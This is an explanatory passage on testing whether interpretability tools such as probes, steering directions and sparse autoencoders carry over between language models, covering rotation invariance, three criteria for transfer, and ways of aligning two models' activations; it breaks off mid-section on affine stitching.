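# Testing whether interpretability findings generalise across models: concept identity, causal effect and reconstruction fidelity

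## Models, features and the tools used to interpret them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding how a network reaches its decisions, which is that knowledge of its mechanisms lets researchers predict its behaviour or control it more precisely. Much of this work concerns one model at a time. A researcher might find that a certain pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B marks harmful requests, and then want to know whether the pattern, or the tool that detected it, is useful for other models. The source model is the one in which the researcher made the finding, and the target model is the one to which they hope to extend it.

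### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it on:

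new h = h + block(h)

At any depth, the vector h is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks have added so far. This vector is called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the field's usual description, in which layers read from the stream and write to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into next-token scores.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Its length is called the model's width. The models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) have widths between 3,584 and 5,120. Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space whose number of dimensions equals the model's width.

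### Concepts as directions

Much interpretability work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that linear subspaces of a network's activations encode concepts (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025, *AxBench*). In the simplest case, each concept has one direction, which is a vector in activation space such as (0.6, 0.8) in two dimensions. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap a little, which researchers call superposition.

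The hypothesis has known exceptions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week, and also the months, on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. Even the circle may be too simple a description. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and switched quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states arranged in a ring. Time of day, the obvious candidate for filling the gaps between days, shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Speaking of "the weekday direction" is therefore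 a problem even within one model.

### Probes, mean differences and interventions

A tool, here, is any object that a researcher makes in order to interpret a model. The probe is the simplest. It is a linear classifier on activations: from texts with and without some concept, the researcher fits a vector w and an offset b so that the score

w · h + b

comes out high when the concept is present. (The dot means: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results.) A few hundred labelled examples are enough, by Tsatsos's account.

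The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting at all:

d = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Both of these only describe activations. To find out what a direction does, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. Steering adds the direction, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it. For a direction r of length one, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two operations as

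steering: h → h + αr

ablation: h → h − (h · r)r

where α sets the strength of the push.

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using a series of directions that ran from a variance-corrected classifier to the plain difference of means. Steering favoured directions nearer the difference of means than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The reason is statistical. Activations that vary a lot within each class make a detector's score noisier, so a good detector gives less weight to the directions in which they vary. The resulting vector separates the classes well but no longer points along the difference between their means.

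### The sparse autoencoder

Probes and mean differences start from a concept that somebody has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from unlabelled activations and learns a large dictionary of vectors from which to rebuild them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by two lines, here with h for the activation:

encoder: f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

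The encoder scores the activation h against every dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero, leaving the sparse code f. The decoder multiplies each dictionary vector by its value in f and adds the results to give the reconstruction ĥ. Training pushes ĥ towards h while penalising or capping the number of non-zero values in f. A latent is one dictionary entry together with its value on each token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, uses a dictionary of about 65,000 entries for activations of 4,096 numbers, with 50 or 100 entries active on a given token.

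A toy case fits on paper. Take activations with two coordinates and a dictionary of three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), to which a researcher has given the invented labels "French", "negation" and "dates". Let the encoder use the same three vectors, let the offsets be zero, and let σ keep only the largest score. For the activation h = (3, 4.2) the arithmetic goes like this:

- The scores are 3, 4.2, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.16.
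- The sparse code is (0, 0, 5.16).
- The reconstruction is 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.096, 4.128).

The reconstruction error is (−0.096, 0.072). Its squared length is 0.0144, about 0.05% of the original vector's 26.64. The SAE has replaced two uninformative numbers with one that a person can interpret, a strength of 5.16 on the "dates" feature.

Researchers can also steer with a latent by setting its value by hand before decoding. How well this works is disputed. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than the simple difference of means on the AxBench benchmark, both at detecting concepts and at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen attributed this partly to the choice of latents. When they used labelled data to select and label latents, steering worked almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, though still worse than prompting the model. A latent's label can therefore be a poor guide to its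 effect, even in the model the SAE was built for.

### How two models can be related

The most closely related models are a base model and its fine-tuned versions. Developers train a base model on a large body of text, then train it further to produce a chat model or a reasoning model. For the reasoning model, they use distillation, which means training on text that a stronger model wrote. In the cases Tsatsos studied, the fine-tuned model has the same architecture and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) as the base model, and its training starts from the base model's weights.

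Models that differ only in their random seed have the same architecture, but each starts from its own random weights. The public set of nine Pythia-70m models, small transformers of about 70 million parameters, is a common test bed.

Models of different sizes in one family usually share a tokeniser, but their activation vectors differ in length. Qwen-Scope lists Qwen3-1.7B with 28 layers and a width of 2,048, and Qwen3-8B with 36 layers and a width of 4,096, so layer 20 of one has no obvious counterpart in the other.

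Models from different families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, differ even more. *SharedSAE* (2026) lists the obstacles as differences in width, architecture, tokenisation and activation scale. Two tokenisers may split the same sentence in different places, so some tokens in one model have no counterpart in the other. Activation scale can also differ greatly. Within a class of texts, Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model.

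### Why coordinates do not carry over

When widths differ, a direction from one model cannot even enter the other's arithmetic. The less visible trouble arises between models of equal width.

Return to the toy activation h = (3, 4.2), and suppose that the next step of the network computes its output with the weights u = (1, 2). The output is u · h = 3 + 8.4 = 11.4. Now build a second network in which every activation makes a quarter turn, from (a, b) to (−b, a), and give the next weights the same turn. The activation becomes (−4.2, 3), the weights become (−2, 1), and the output is 8.4 + 3 = 11.4, as before. This works for every input and every rotation. If Q is the rotation matrix, then QᵀQ is the identity, and

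(Qu) · (Qh) = uᵀQᵀQh = u · h

The second turn is essential. With the old weights and the turned activation, the output would be 1.8.

These two networks have the same input-output behaviour. However, applying the first network's SAE to the second network's activation (−4.2, 3) gives scores of −4.2, 3 and −0.12, so the SAE keeps the second latent and reconstructs (0, 3). The reconstruction misses about two thirds of the activation's squared length, and the latent it uses is labelled "negation", whereas the one used for the first network's corresponding activation was labelled "dates".

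Real transformers have the same freedom. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that rotating the whole residual stream, starting from the token vectors, leaves the model's output unchanged if every matrix that reads from the stream undoes the rotation. Many transformers rescale the vector by its length between blocks, which still works because a rotation preserves length. An older rescaling step, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on the axes, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move that subtraction into the neighbouring weights. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a trained model. Its predictions became only slightly worse, by much less than the difference between two training runs with different seeds.

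Little in training therefore favours one orientation over another, and "direction 17" in one model has no meaning in another trained independently. However, Elhage and colleagues also found that at a typical layer 20 to 60 of their model's 1,280 coordinates take extreme values, which should not happen if all axes were alike. They tentatively attribute this to the optimiser, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. This gives the axes some special status, but it does not determine which role each axis will have in another training run.

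Experiments on models trained from different random seeds fit the argument. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took an SAE from one Pythia-70m model and applied it to the others. In the later layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation between each pair of models, the same SAE reproduced 85% to 99% of the variation. But rotation does not explain the whole difference, because even after the correction, a latent's values in one model correlated only moderately with its values in another (0.25 to 0.44 on average, depending on the layer). These models are also very small.

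By contrast, a fine-tuned model starts training from the base model's weights, and so from its coordinates. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to a distilled and a chat successor of each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost exactly 90 degrees apart. The probes' AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed little on the main test set, by between −0.011 and +0.027. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), an SAE trained on a base model did nearly as well in the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version, but not at the deepest layer.

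### What it costs to start again

Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. To build it, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computation as it took to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of activations. After Gemma 3 came out, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained a new suite for it, *Gemma Scope 2*. Probes take much less computation, but each new model still requires researchers to extract activations, fit the probes again and sometimes collect new labels. Every base model in Tsatsos's study had at least two successors within months.

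Reuse is already common as a result. McDougall and colleagues started from base-model SAEs when training SAEs for their chat models, which sped up training. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a fitted map to carry SAEs from small models to larger ones, and report that starting from a transferred SAE can halve the compute needed to train the larger one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a base model's SAE to analyse fine-tuned models, citing earlier evidence that such SAEs transfer well. Reuse saves compute, but it carries the risk shown in the quarter-turn example, where an SAE applied to the wrong model still produces a code and a label that look just like correct ones.

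## Stating what is supposed to transfer

Researchers need a claim that can fail. "This feature generalises" is too vague to refute easily, because very different results could be cited to support it: a rerun of the method that found something similar, an old vector that still separates two sets of texts, or an SAE whose reconstruction error stayed low in the new model.

Loose wording of this kind is common in the field. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had a language model, under human oversight, classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The figure is rough, since seven language models that repeated the work gave estimates between 34% and 66%. The paper also offers a checklist for authors, which ends with the line "This applies to: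 (and not beyond)". Older sciences have the same problem. *External Validity* (2015) quotes Campbell and Stanley's 1963 question to experimenters about which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect extends to. A claim about two neural networks needs similar details.

### The blanks in the claim

A claim of generalisation becomes testable once it has this form:

> Object O, found in source S, has counterpart O′ in target T under correspondence C. On inputs X, O′ keeps property P to within tolerance ε, compared with B.

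The object meant to transfer can be a recipe for finding something, a single direction, an SAE latent, a latent's label, a whole dictionary, or a circuit, which is a set of model components that together produce some behaviour. Some objects cannot carry over. Each attention block contains several attention heads, which each select earlier tokens to draw information from. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott imagines a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14m, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do the same job if the model is retrained from another seed. The claim that some heads link adjectives to their noun could still hold after retraining.

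A transfer claim needs to specify its source and target by more than a model's name. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, so changing any one of them makes a different target. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes extrapolation across scale, where a small model stands in for a larger one, and extrapolation between model families. In both cases it treats the sameness of the effect as an explicit assumption. The direction of transfer matters too. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering directions both ways between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. For sentiment, the probe and the steering direction both met the standard for "strongly shared" when transferred from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. No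 pair transferred from Qwen met that standard.

The correspondence specifies which object in the target model is the counterpart of the source object. For a fine-tuned model, it may be the same vector at the same layer. Between model families, the correspondence is often a fitted map, and the right map depends on what the object is for. Sadeghi and Becker transfer a steering direction with a map from source activations to target activations, because the direction is a displacement that they will add to the target's activations. A probe has to score the target's activations, so they build its counterpart from a map from target activations to source activations.

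A match on one set of inputs may not hold on another. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that two models can agree closely just because the test inputs are easy. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral Wikipedia sentences. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on new sentences of that sort, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

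The tolerance sets how much loss the claim allows. Sadeghi and Becker decided before their experiment that a carried direction with at least 80% of the native one's performance would count as strongly shared, and one with less than 50% as weakly shared. Nine of the twelve combinations of model pair and concept were inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure fell between the two limits. Sadeghi and Becker describe the limits as round values, not estimates. Another team could defend different limits, provided it chose them before seeing the results.

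A high overlap score means little without a baseline. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict the next step of a proof and tested whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero shared a circuit. They listed the ten top-ranked attention heads in each model and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The result was 0.666, but tie-breaking had inflated it. Many heads had tied scores, and the software ranked tied heads by their order in the model, which was the same for both. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028. A second measure, the overlap between groups of connections, was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline.

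### Recipe, tool and conclusion

"It generalises" can mean that the method works when rerun on the target model, that the finished tool works there, or that the scientific conclusion holds there. Sadeghi and Becker's study contains a claim of each kind.

The recipe for probes worked in all three models, giving an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 for both concepts when run separately in each. Because each run used the model's own activations, it could not show whether Llama's probe works in Qwen. Testing the probe itself meant carrying it from one model to another. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance AUC, and carried steering directions had 44% to 93% of the native direction's effect.

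The conclusions differed in how well they transferred. In all three models, the best directions for steering were nearer the difference of means. A second finding, that some intermediate direction steers clearly better than the plain difference of means, held in every model for sentiment, where the effect was 27% to 56% stronger, but in none for truthfulness. Even for sentiment, the advantage shrank or disappeared when the same texts were used for probing and steering.

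A conclusion may also need splitting before anyone can test it elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They found features for candidate rhyme words active at the line break before the line begins. When they suppressed these features and injected another word's feature, the ending changed only if they intervened at that line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, reran a version of this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The tool could not carry over, because Anthropic had used its own unreleased cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Jacopin used public transcoders, and divided the conclusion into three claims:

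- The intervention works at only one position in the text.
- That position is the line break.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

Only the claim about a single position held, and it held in all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The effective position was at the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme word, where random features also have most of their influence. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two combinations. In one of the others, the intervention raised the injected word's probability by a factor of 157, to 4.5 in a million.

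Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the line break. In a final test without transcoders, Jacopin replaced the whole activation there with one from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin summarises the experiment as reproducing the original figure's "shape, not its mechanism".

This does not refute the finding about Claude, because the open models are far smaller and Jacopin had to change the method. The Anthropic team traced features back from the finished line, whereas Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form. Jacopin also cites work by Hanna and Ameisen, who did find rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges with scale.

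How much can transfer depends on how similar models are in general. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that similarly trained models all learn the same features and circuits, from a weak one, that they follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. The small networks in that study all used the same algorithm for a family of mathematical tasks but built it from considerably different representations, which favours the weak hypothesis. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), detailed findings and the methods based on them should transfer more readily if the strong hypothesis is true, but if only the weak one is true, even a complete understanding of one model may not extend to others. In that case, a conclusion about the algorithm could still hold in a new model even if every tool had to be rebuilt.

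Researchers can even test whether two models share an algorithm without saying what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of a model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour. If two models share an interpretation, a variant of the first model should resemble the second about as often as it resembles the first.

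In the test task, the model reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave the drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families solve this task differently. There is therefore good reason to expect a conclusion about Pythia-160M to hold for Pythia-2.8B, but little reason to expect it to hold for GPT-2.

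### Trott's five axes of correspondence

Neuroscientists compare cells across brains that are never identical, using properties such as gene expression, connections and firing patterns. Trott applies this idea to language models and proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model may correspond to one in another.

Induction heads are an example. If a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and later the word "Ada" again, an induction head attends to the token that came after the first "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace".

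| Axis | What matches across models | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The components do the same job, wherever they are | Heads that fit the definition appear in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | They emerge at a similar point in training | They follow similar curves during training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | They tend to be at similar relative depths |
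| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | They work with a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space | Trott knows of no test |

Trott calls function the minimal standard, and probably the only axis on which two circuits must agree to count as doing the same thing. Trott argues that the other four axes still matter, because it is informative to learn that two circuits do the same job but emerge at different times, and because agreement on more axes strengthens the case that they are the same circuit. This seems right, but the axes do not all add independent evidence. For example, researchers define an induction circuit partly by its link to a previous-token head, so two induction circuits will agree on the relational axis partly by definition.

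The same pair of models can also agree on one axis and differ on another. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) measured how much dedicated circuitry two independently trained code models have for each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. The rankings of constructs by amount of circuitry correlated at about 0.65 between the models. But the layers with the most construct-specific signal were 17 to 19 in the Qwen model and 6 to 7 in the DeepSeek model, so a layer number from one would point to the wrong place in the other. With only two models, the study cannot identify the cause of this difference.

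*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) defines functional universality as two networks, or parts of them, having the same input-output behaviour. Trott uses "function" in a different sense, closer to that paper's "implementation universality", in which individual components of different models specialise in the same computation.

The axes describe mechanisms, whereas concept identity, causal effect and reconstruction fidelity are tests for a feature or a tool. The functional axis covers both concept identity and causal effect, because a component's function includes what activates it and what it causes. In the essay, Trott describes shared function in causal terms: knocking out each circuit changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. But the experiment in Trott's paper measured only the heads' attention patterns, which Trott says are not enough to establish function.

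The developmental, positional and relational axes are mainly useful for filling in the correspondence blank, since researchers can use them to choose which layer or component to try as the counterpart. The configurational axis is closest to reconstruction fidelity. An SAE can reconstruct another model's activations only if they lie near combinations of its dictionary vectors, perhaps after a fitted map. But a mechanism has no reconstruction error, so none of the axes can replace that criterion.

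### The three criteria

Let h(x) be the target's activation on input x, and let f(x) be the strength of the carried feature on x. Let c(x) be 1 if the concept is present in x and 0 if it is absent.

Concept identity means that the feature responds to the same concept in both models. In the target, f(x) should be high where c(x) = 1 and low where c(x) = 0, as it was in the source. One way to express this is

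P( f(x⁺) > f(x⁻) ) ≥ 1 − ε

where x⁺ is a random input with the concept and x⁻ a random input without it. The left-hand side is the AUC. A high value is necessary but does not settle the matter, because a feature labelled "harmful request" could score well by responding to violent words. The label also has to do better than such rivals.

Causal effect means that intervening on the feature changes the target's behaviour as predicted from the source. Let y(x) measure the behaviour, for instance the probability that the model refuses. If d is the carried direction and α the strength of the push, the effect in the target is

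E_T = average over x of [ y(x) with h + αd in place of h, minus y(x) without the change ]

We predict the effect in the target model as E* = g(E_S), where E_S is the effect in the source model and g is a rule such as "the effect is the same when the push is the same fraction of the activation's length". The criterion holds if the actual effect in the target, E_T, has the same sign as E* and differs from it by at most ε.

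An effect is "predictable" here only if researchers forecast its size and sign from the source, using a rule they fix before testing the target. Tuning the strength in the target and reporting the best result shows only that some strength works. This matters because the best strength can vary widely. It ranged from 1 to 25 in Jacopin's seven combinations. Sadeghi and Becker scaled every push to the length of the activation, and still used strengths ten times smaller in Gemma than in the other two models. Their steering figures are also recoveries, which compare a carried direction with the target's native one. A recovery of 80% shows that the carried direction is a good substitute, but researchers could not have forecast the size of the effect from the source alone.

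Reconstruction fidelity means that the carried tool rebuilds the target's activations well enough for the target to work as before. It applies to a dictionary as a whole, since a single direction captures only a small part of most activations. If ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, then

explained variance = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average. Researchers must test the second half of the definition separately, by replacing h with ĥ while the model runs and measuring how much worse its predictions become.

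Joshi and colleagues explain why one kind of evidence cannot replace another. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable at that layer. A steering vector that induces refusal shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it may not be the mechanism the model itself uses to refuse. A low SAE reconstruction error shows that the SAE provides one sparse description of the activations, but other dictionaries might reconstruct them equally well using features with different meanings.

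### Why no two criteria imply the third

In a pair of toy models, any one criterion can fail while the other two hold. An activation in the source model has two independent coordinates, a = (a₁, a₂), each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first coordinate is high on French text, and the feature direction e₁ = (1, 0) is labelled "French". The model's output is w · a, with weights w = (1, 0), and represents a score for answering in French. The tool carried over to the target model is a dictionary that rebuilds both coordinates exactly. Adding 2e₁ to an activation in the source raises the output by 2, so the predicted increase in the target is also 2.

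Suppose first that the target computes the same activations but has the weights w = (0, 1). The concept and the reconstruction carry over, because the first coordinate is still high on French text and the dictionary still explains 100% of the variance. But the causal effect is now zero, because adding 2e₁ to the activation (1, 0.5) gives (3, 0.5) and the output remains 0.5.

Now suppose the target has the original weights and a third coordinate with variance 9 that does not affect the output, so w = (1, 0, 0). The first coordinate is still high on French text, and adding 2e₁ still raises the output by 2. The dictionary has nothing for the third coordinate and leaves it at its average of zero, so it explains only 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%, of the variance. Replacing the activation with this reconstruction would not change the output, because the missing coordinate has zero weight. But if the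 model has a second output that depends on the third coordinate, the reconstruction removes that coordinate's contribution to it. Fidelity then fails both as explained variance and as preservation of the model's outputs, while the French feature keeps its meaning and its effect.

Finally, suppose the target again has two coordinates and the weights (1, 0), but its first coordinate is high on legal text and not on French. If the values have the same spread as before, the explained variance is 100%. Adding 2e₁ raises the score for answering in French by 2, as predicted. Only the label is wrong, so anyone who used the feature to detect French would detect legal text instead.

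In the quarter-turn example, two different internal representations supported the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that, in two-layer linear networks, the same representations can also support different functions. As in the first toy case, changing only the later layers can change the function. A neuron with no outgoing weight, like the unused third coordinate, changes the representation but not the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe also altered the hidden activations of a handwritten-digit classifier for 1,024 images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's predicted class for any training image.

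Real models may not often differ this much. Braun and colleagues also show that robustness to noise in the weights makes a network's representations reflect the task, so training may keep models more alike than the proofs require. The toy cases show only that a researcher has to measure each criterion. At least one of these differences does occur in real models. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 translation features recurred in every setting, but only one per model had the expected effect.

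### One vague claim, rewritten

Suppose that a team writes, "The harmful-request feature in our chat model generalises to the medical version." The feature is one latent of an SAE for layer 16 of the chat model, and the medical version is a fine-tuned copy of that model. The correspondence is the simplest available, with the same layer, the same vectors and no fitted map. With invented numbers, the sentence becomes three claims, each of which could turn out false:

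1. Concept identity: on 1,000 new English requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but just as violently worded, the latent will have an AUC of at least 0.90 in the medical model. This will be at most 0.03 below the best latent of an SAE trained on the medical model itself.
2. Causal effect: in the chat model, adding the latent's vector at a tenth of the average activation length raised the refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from 2% to 42%, a rise of 40 points. The same relative push will raise the medical model's rate on those requests by 30 to 50 points, and ten random vectors of the same length will each raise it by less than 5.
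3. Reconstruction fidelity: on a million tokens of medical text, the chat model's whole SAE will explain at least 90% as much of the variance at layer 16 of the medical model as an SAE trained there. With the carried SAE's reconstruction in place, the medical model's next-token loss will be at most 2% higher than with the native SAE's.

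## Linking the activations of two models

Methods for finding a tool's counterpart in another model differ in how many adjustable parameters they have. Reusing the source model's vector unchanged involves none, a fitted map has millions, and a dictionary trained on both models at once has even more. Methods with more parameters can link less closely related models, but they can also produce agreement that doesn't exist between the models themselves.

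### Reusing the same coordinates

The simplest way to link two models is to apply the source model's vector or SAE, unchanged, at the same layer of the target model. This assumes that training has not rotated the target's activation space relative to the source's, so in practice it is used between base models and their fine-tuned versions.

Since nothing is fitted, overfitting cannot explain a good result. A bad result could mean either that the second model lacks the feature or that it represents the feature in different coordinates. Fitting a rotation and repeating the test can distinguish these explanations, as it did for McCann's Pythia models.

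If the native tool's training started from the source's SAE, as in *Gemma Scope 2*, its latents may still match the source latents with the same numbers partly because they began as copies of them. When Chen and colleagues trained an SAE starting from one they had carried over from a smaller model, its vectors stayed closer to their initial directions than randomly initialised vectors did to theirs.

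### Pairing activations when tokens differ

Researchers estimate every looser link from pairs of activations, one from each model, taken at the same place in the same text. If the models share a tokeniser, token 12 in one model pairs with token 12 in the other. If they use different tokenisers, the token positions no longer line up.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solve this by matching stretches of text. Suppose that one tokeniser has a single token for "1989" and another splits it into "198" and "9":

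1. The algorithm compares the next token from each model. "1989" and "198" do not match.
2. It extends whichever stretch is shorter, so the second becomes "198" plus "9".
3. The two stretches now contain the same text, and the algorithm keeps one activation from each model, at the last token of the stretch.

The last token is the sensible choice because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no earlier token's activation can reflect the whole stretch of text. *SharedSAE* extends the method to any number of tokenisers.

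In a check on 1,000 texts, the algorithm aligned 992 completely for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. Most failures involved curly quotation marks, emoji or other unusual characters. After a failure the algorithm drops the rest of the text, but failures are rare enough that little data is lost. The algorithm also deliberately skips special tokens, such as the markers that open a turn in a chat. This omission is more serious, because a feature that fires mainly on those markers will hardly appear in the paired data.

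Coarser pairings avoid token alignment. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) uses one activation per prompt, taken at the last token. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses each coordinate's highest value in a passage. Taking the maximum discards the token's position, so a feature for chess moves and a feature for chess players' names will look alike if the same passages contain both moves and names.

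Even with a shared tokeniser, two models' activations are hard to compare if the preceding text differs, because each activation depends on all the text before it. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, avoids the official chat template because the template often breaks the base model. Using it for the chat model alone would have given the two models different text. The replication used plain speaker labels instead, so it may have missed features tied to the template.

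### Fitting a linear map

Given many pairs, with x for the source activation and y for the target activation, a researcher can look for the matrix that best turns one into the other. Two versions are common. With the averages subtracted from both sides, they are

orthogonal Procrustes: minimise Σ |y − Rx|², subject to RᵀR = I

ridge regression: minimise Σ |y − Wx|² + λ|W|²

where |W|² is the sum of the squared entries of W.

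Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles, so it assumes that the two sets of activations have the same shape and differ only in orientation. Ashkboos and colleagues proved that a transformer's activations can be rotated or reflected without changing its output, if its weights are adjusted to match, but models trained separately may differ in other ways too. In its plain form, Procrustes also needs both sets of activations to have the same width.

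Ridge regression assumes only that the target's activation is roughly a linear function of the source's. The fitted map W can stretch some directions, shrink others and connect models of any width. The term weighted by λ penalises large entries in W, which stops the map from fitting chance patterns in directions where the data hardly vary. Between two models of width 4,096, W has about 16.8 million free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation.

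A more flexible map between two models' activations does not always work better. Puri and colleagues compared five ways of linking various models to a labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and Procrustes did better than the more flexible linear regression both at finding features for a given concept and at steering.

The objective used to fit the map matters at least as much as the map's form. In model stitching, researchers run the first part of one network, apply a fitted map to its activations, and finish the computation in the second part of another network. If they train the map to make the combined network succeed at a task, the result can be misleading. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched an image classifier that had seen only patches of plain colour into one trained on grey handwritten digits. The combined network labelled the colours with 100%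 accuracy, although no image contained a digit. The map only had to send each colour to activations that the second network classifies as some digit. They also successfully stitched in clusters of random noise.

Ten colours and ten digits are an easy case, and language modelling leaves a map far less room to succeed in this way. But the problem also appears within a single network. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) used maps to find which layer of an image classifier is most similar to a given layer of the same classifier. The correct answer is the given layer itself. Maps trained on the task picked it only 64% of the time in one architecture and 24% in another, while maps fitted directly to the activations picked it every time. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task training produces activations unlike any the second network would compute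 itself, but that its later layers still turn them into correct answers. A map meant to carry interpretability tools between models should therefore be fitted to activations and tested on text not used to fit it.

Linking two models also requires choosing a layer in each. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model and take the layer of the larger one whose main directions of variation correlate best with the smaller model's layer. This links layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B. Armstrong and colleagues mostly use the same relative depth in both models. Neither rule is certain to find the corresponding layer. When Balogh and Jelasity compared copies of a network trained from different random weights, direct matching of activations identified the corresponding layer 92.5% of the time in one architecture but only 25% in the other, a small vision transformer. Trying every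 layer and reporting the one where the transferred tool works best would also manufacture agreement.

### Affine stitching and the transferred SAE

Chen and colleagues apply direct matching to pairs of language models from the same family. An affine map is a matrix plus an offset, and they fit two of them together, one up from the small model A to the large model B and one down:

T↑(h_A) = P↑h_A + b↑

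T↓(h_B) = P↓h_B + b↓

For each token, the loss has four terms:

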